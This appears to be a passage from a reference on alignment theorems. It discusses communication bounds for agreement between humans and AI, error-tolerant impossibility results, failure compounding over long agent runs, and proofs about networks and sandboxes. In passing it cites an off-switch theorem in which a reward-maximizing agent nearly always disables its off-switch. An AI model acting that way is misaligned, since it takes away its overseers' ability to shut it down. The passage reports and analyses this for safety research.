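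That reasoning holds for lower bounds, which limit every possible method, but most of the paper's alarming numbers are upper bounds, which show how long a particular method could take. For one person and one AI with unlimited computing power, the number of messages is at most proportional to D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible situations. For agents with limited computing power, the bound grows exponentially with D.

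In one of Nayebi's examples, the bound for two agents has more than 26 billion digits, even though D is 1. There is only one possible situation, and both agents can evaluate it, so they agree without exchanging any messages. The size of the bound comes from the method and the proof, not from the difficulty of agreeing.

The lower bound is that some sets of tasks require a number of bits at least proportional to MN² log(1/ε). For one task, one person and one AI, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the proof requires only about 5.5 bits. The number becomes impractical only with very many tasks or agents.

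The dependence on N is doubtful because the proof adds up the bits that each pair of agents needs, even though one message can inform many pairs. In the proof's example, the agents have to agree on the sum of their private numbers. If they all reported to a coordinator who sent everyone the total, the number of bits would grow only slightly faster than N.

The dependence on M, the number of tasks, is more convincing, but the proof uses unrelated tasks, so agreeing on one doesn't help with the next. Real tasks overlap, and a model that has learned not to delete people's files without asking can apply this to thousands of tasks. Nayebi advises limiting the number of tasks and possible situations, and starting the AI with beliefs close to people's. This is sensible even if the barriers are lower than the paper suggests.

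### When assumptions are nearly true

The theorems about containment and hallucination show that no system can be right in every case, but relaxing that requirement slightly can remove the obstacle entirely. Suzuki and colleagues compare this to data compression. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and someone wants to record a million tosses in a fixed number of bits. They need a million bits to be able to record every possible sequence, but 475,000 are enough if they accept a chance of failure well below one in a million.

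An impossibility result that tolerates small errors is much better evidence about real systems than one that doesn't. The off-switch theorem from the start of this reference tolerates them, since an agent that nearly maximizes reward still nearly always disables the switch. The prompting theorem doesn't depend on perfection either. So the claim that impossibility results carry over more readily than possibility results is most plausible for those that tolerate small errors, provided their other assumptions hold.

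Possibility results need the same test. Suzuki and colleagues assume that every answer in the training data is correct, which is never quite true. But they note that the argument essentially works as long as the most common answer to each question is acceptable. Suppose each question appears 25 times, and each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that most of the answers to a question are wrong is then about one in 6 million, so the conclusion nearly holds even though the assumption is only nearly true. If the errors come from a popular misconception, however, they aren't independent, and more answers per question won't help.

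Guarantees about long sequences of actions are much more fragile. Suppose a theorem shows, trivially, that an agent which is safe at every step is safe for its whole run. If the agent actually fails at 1 step in 10,000, the theorem's assumption holds at 99.99% of steps. But if failures are independent, the chance of getting through 100,000 steps without one is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. To keep the chance of any failure over those 100,000 steps below 1%, the agent could fail at no more than about 1 step in 10 million.

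The result also depends on how failures cluster. If one run in 10,000 fails at every step and the others never fail, 99.99% of runs are safe, but the average failure rate per step is the same as if every run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step. A developer who measures only the average can't distinguish these cases. A theorem with an explicit error term can at least show which measurements matter. Nayebi's bound for imperfect corrigible agents does this, although it grows too fast to be useful.

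### Can theorems about learning systems be relevant?

Researchers disagree about how often anyone will find assumptions that are close enough to true. In one online exchange, a software verification specialist offered $1,000 for a proof about a standard image classifier that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99% accuracy. The proof had to show, without running the network, how much changing the last bit of one pixel could change the output. The specialist also offered to bet that nobody would prove anything comparable about a model like GPT-3 by 2040.

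Another participant outlined a solution that relies on the computer's rounding. Pixel values run from 0 to 255. If the first layer's weights are extremely small, rounding turns every value up to 127 into exactly 0, and a later step turns every higher value into exactly 1. Changing the last bit never turns 127 into 128, so it cannot change the output. The specialist was happy to pay if this worked, but thought it was nothing like a useful safety proof.

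The trick works because it changes the network to suit the proof. Some theorists expect to do this in earnest by designing networks that are easier to prove things about. One of them also objected that the challenge was about the wrong kind of theorem. This theorist wanted a general theory based on assumptions about the world and people, for example that people are approximately rational, with experiments to supply the numbers. The specialist agreed that combining theory with experiments could be valuable, but doubted that anyone could state realistic assumptions about people, or that proofs about simpler systems would give reliable guarantees for large networks.

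The main argument for theorems is that they might hold for systems more capable than any that people have tested, including successors, and in unfamiliar situations. This matters most if developers won't get to learn from their mistakes. Critics reply that anyone who expects only one attempt should work on getting more attempts. They also worry that a proof could leave out important details, for example by assuming infinitely small training steps when real steps are large enough to send the network toward a different result. Defenders would start with weak assumptions and test each theorem before building on it.

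In a discussion of *a brief case for theorems*, one commenter wrote that proofs in deep learning "have by and large been a failure". Others pointed to cryptography, planes and trains as areas where proofs help. These examples are encouraging, but they involve software that engineers write to meet a specification, not algorithms that a network learns in training. Infinite-width theory is a closer precedent, because researchers could quickly test its predictions on real networks.

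Some verification researchers have given up on proving things about the networks and want to verify the software around them instead, such as sandboxes and operating systems. This avoids having to describe what a network has learned. But a proof that a sandbox's code meets its specification doesn't rule out attacks that the specification omits, such as working out a secret from how long a computation takes.
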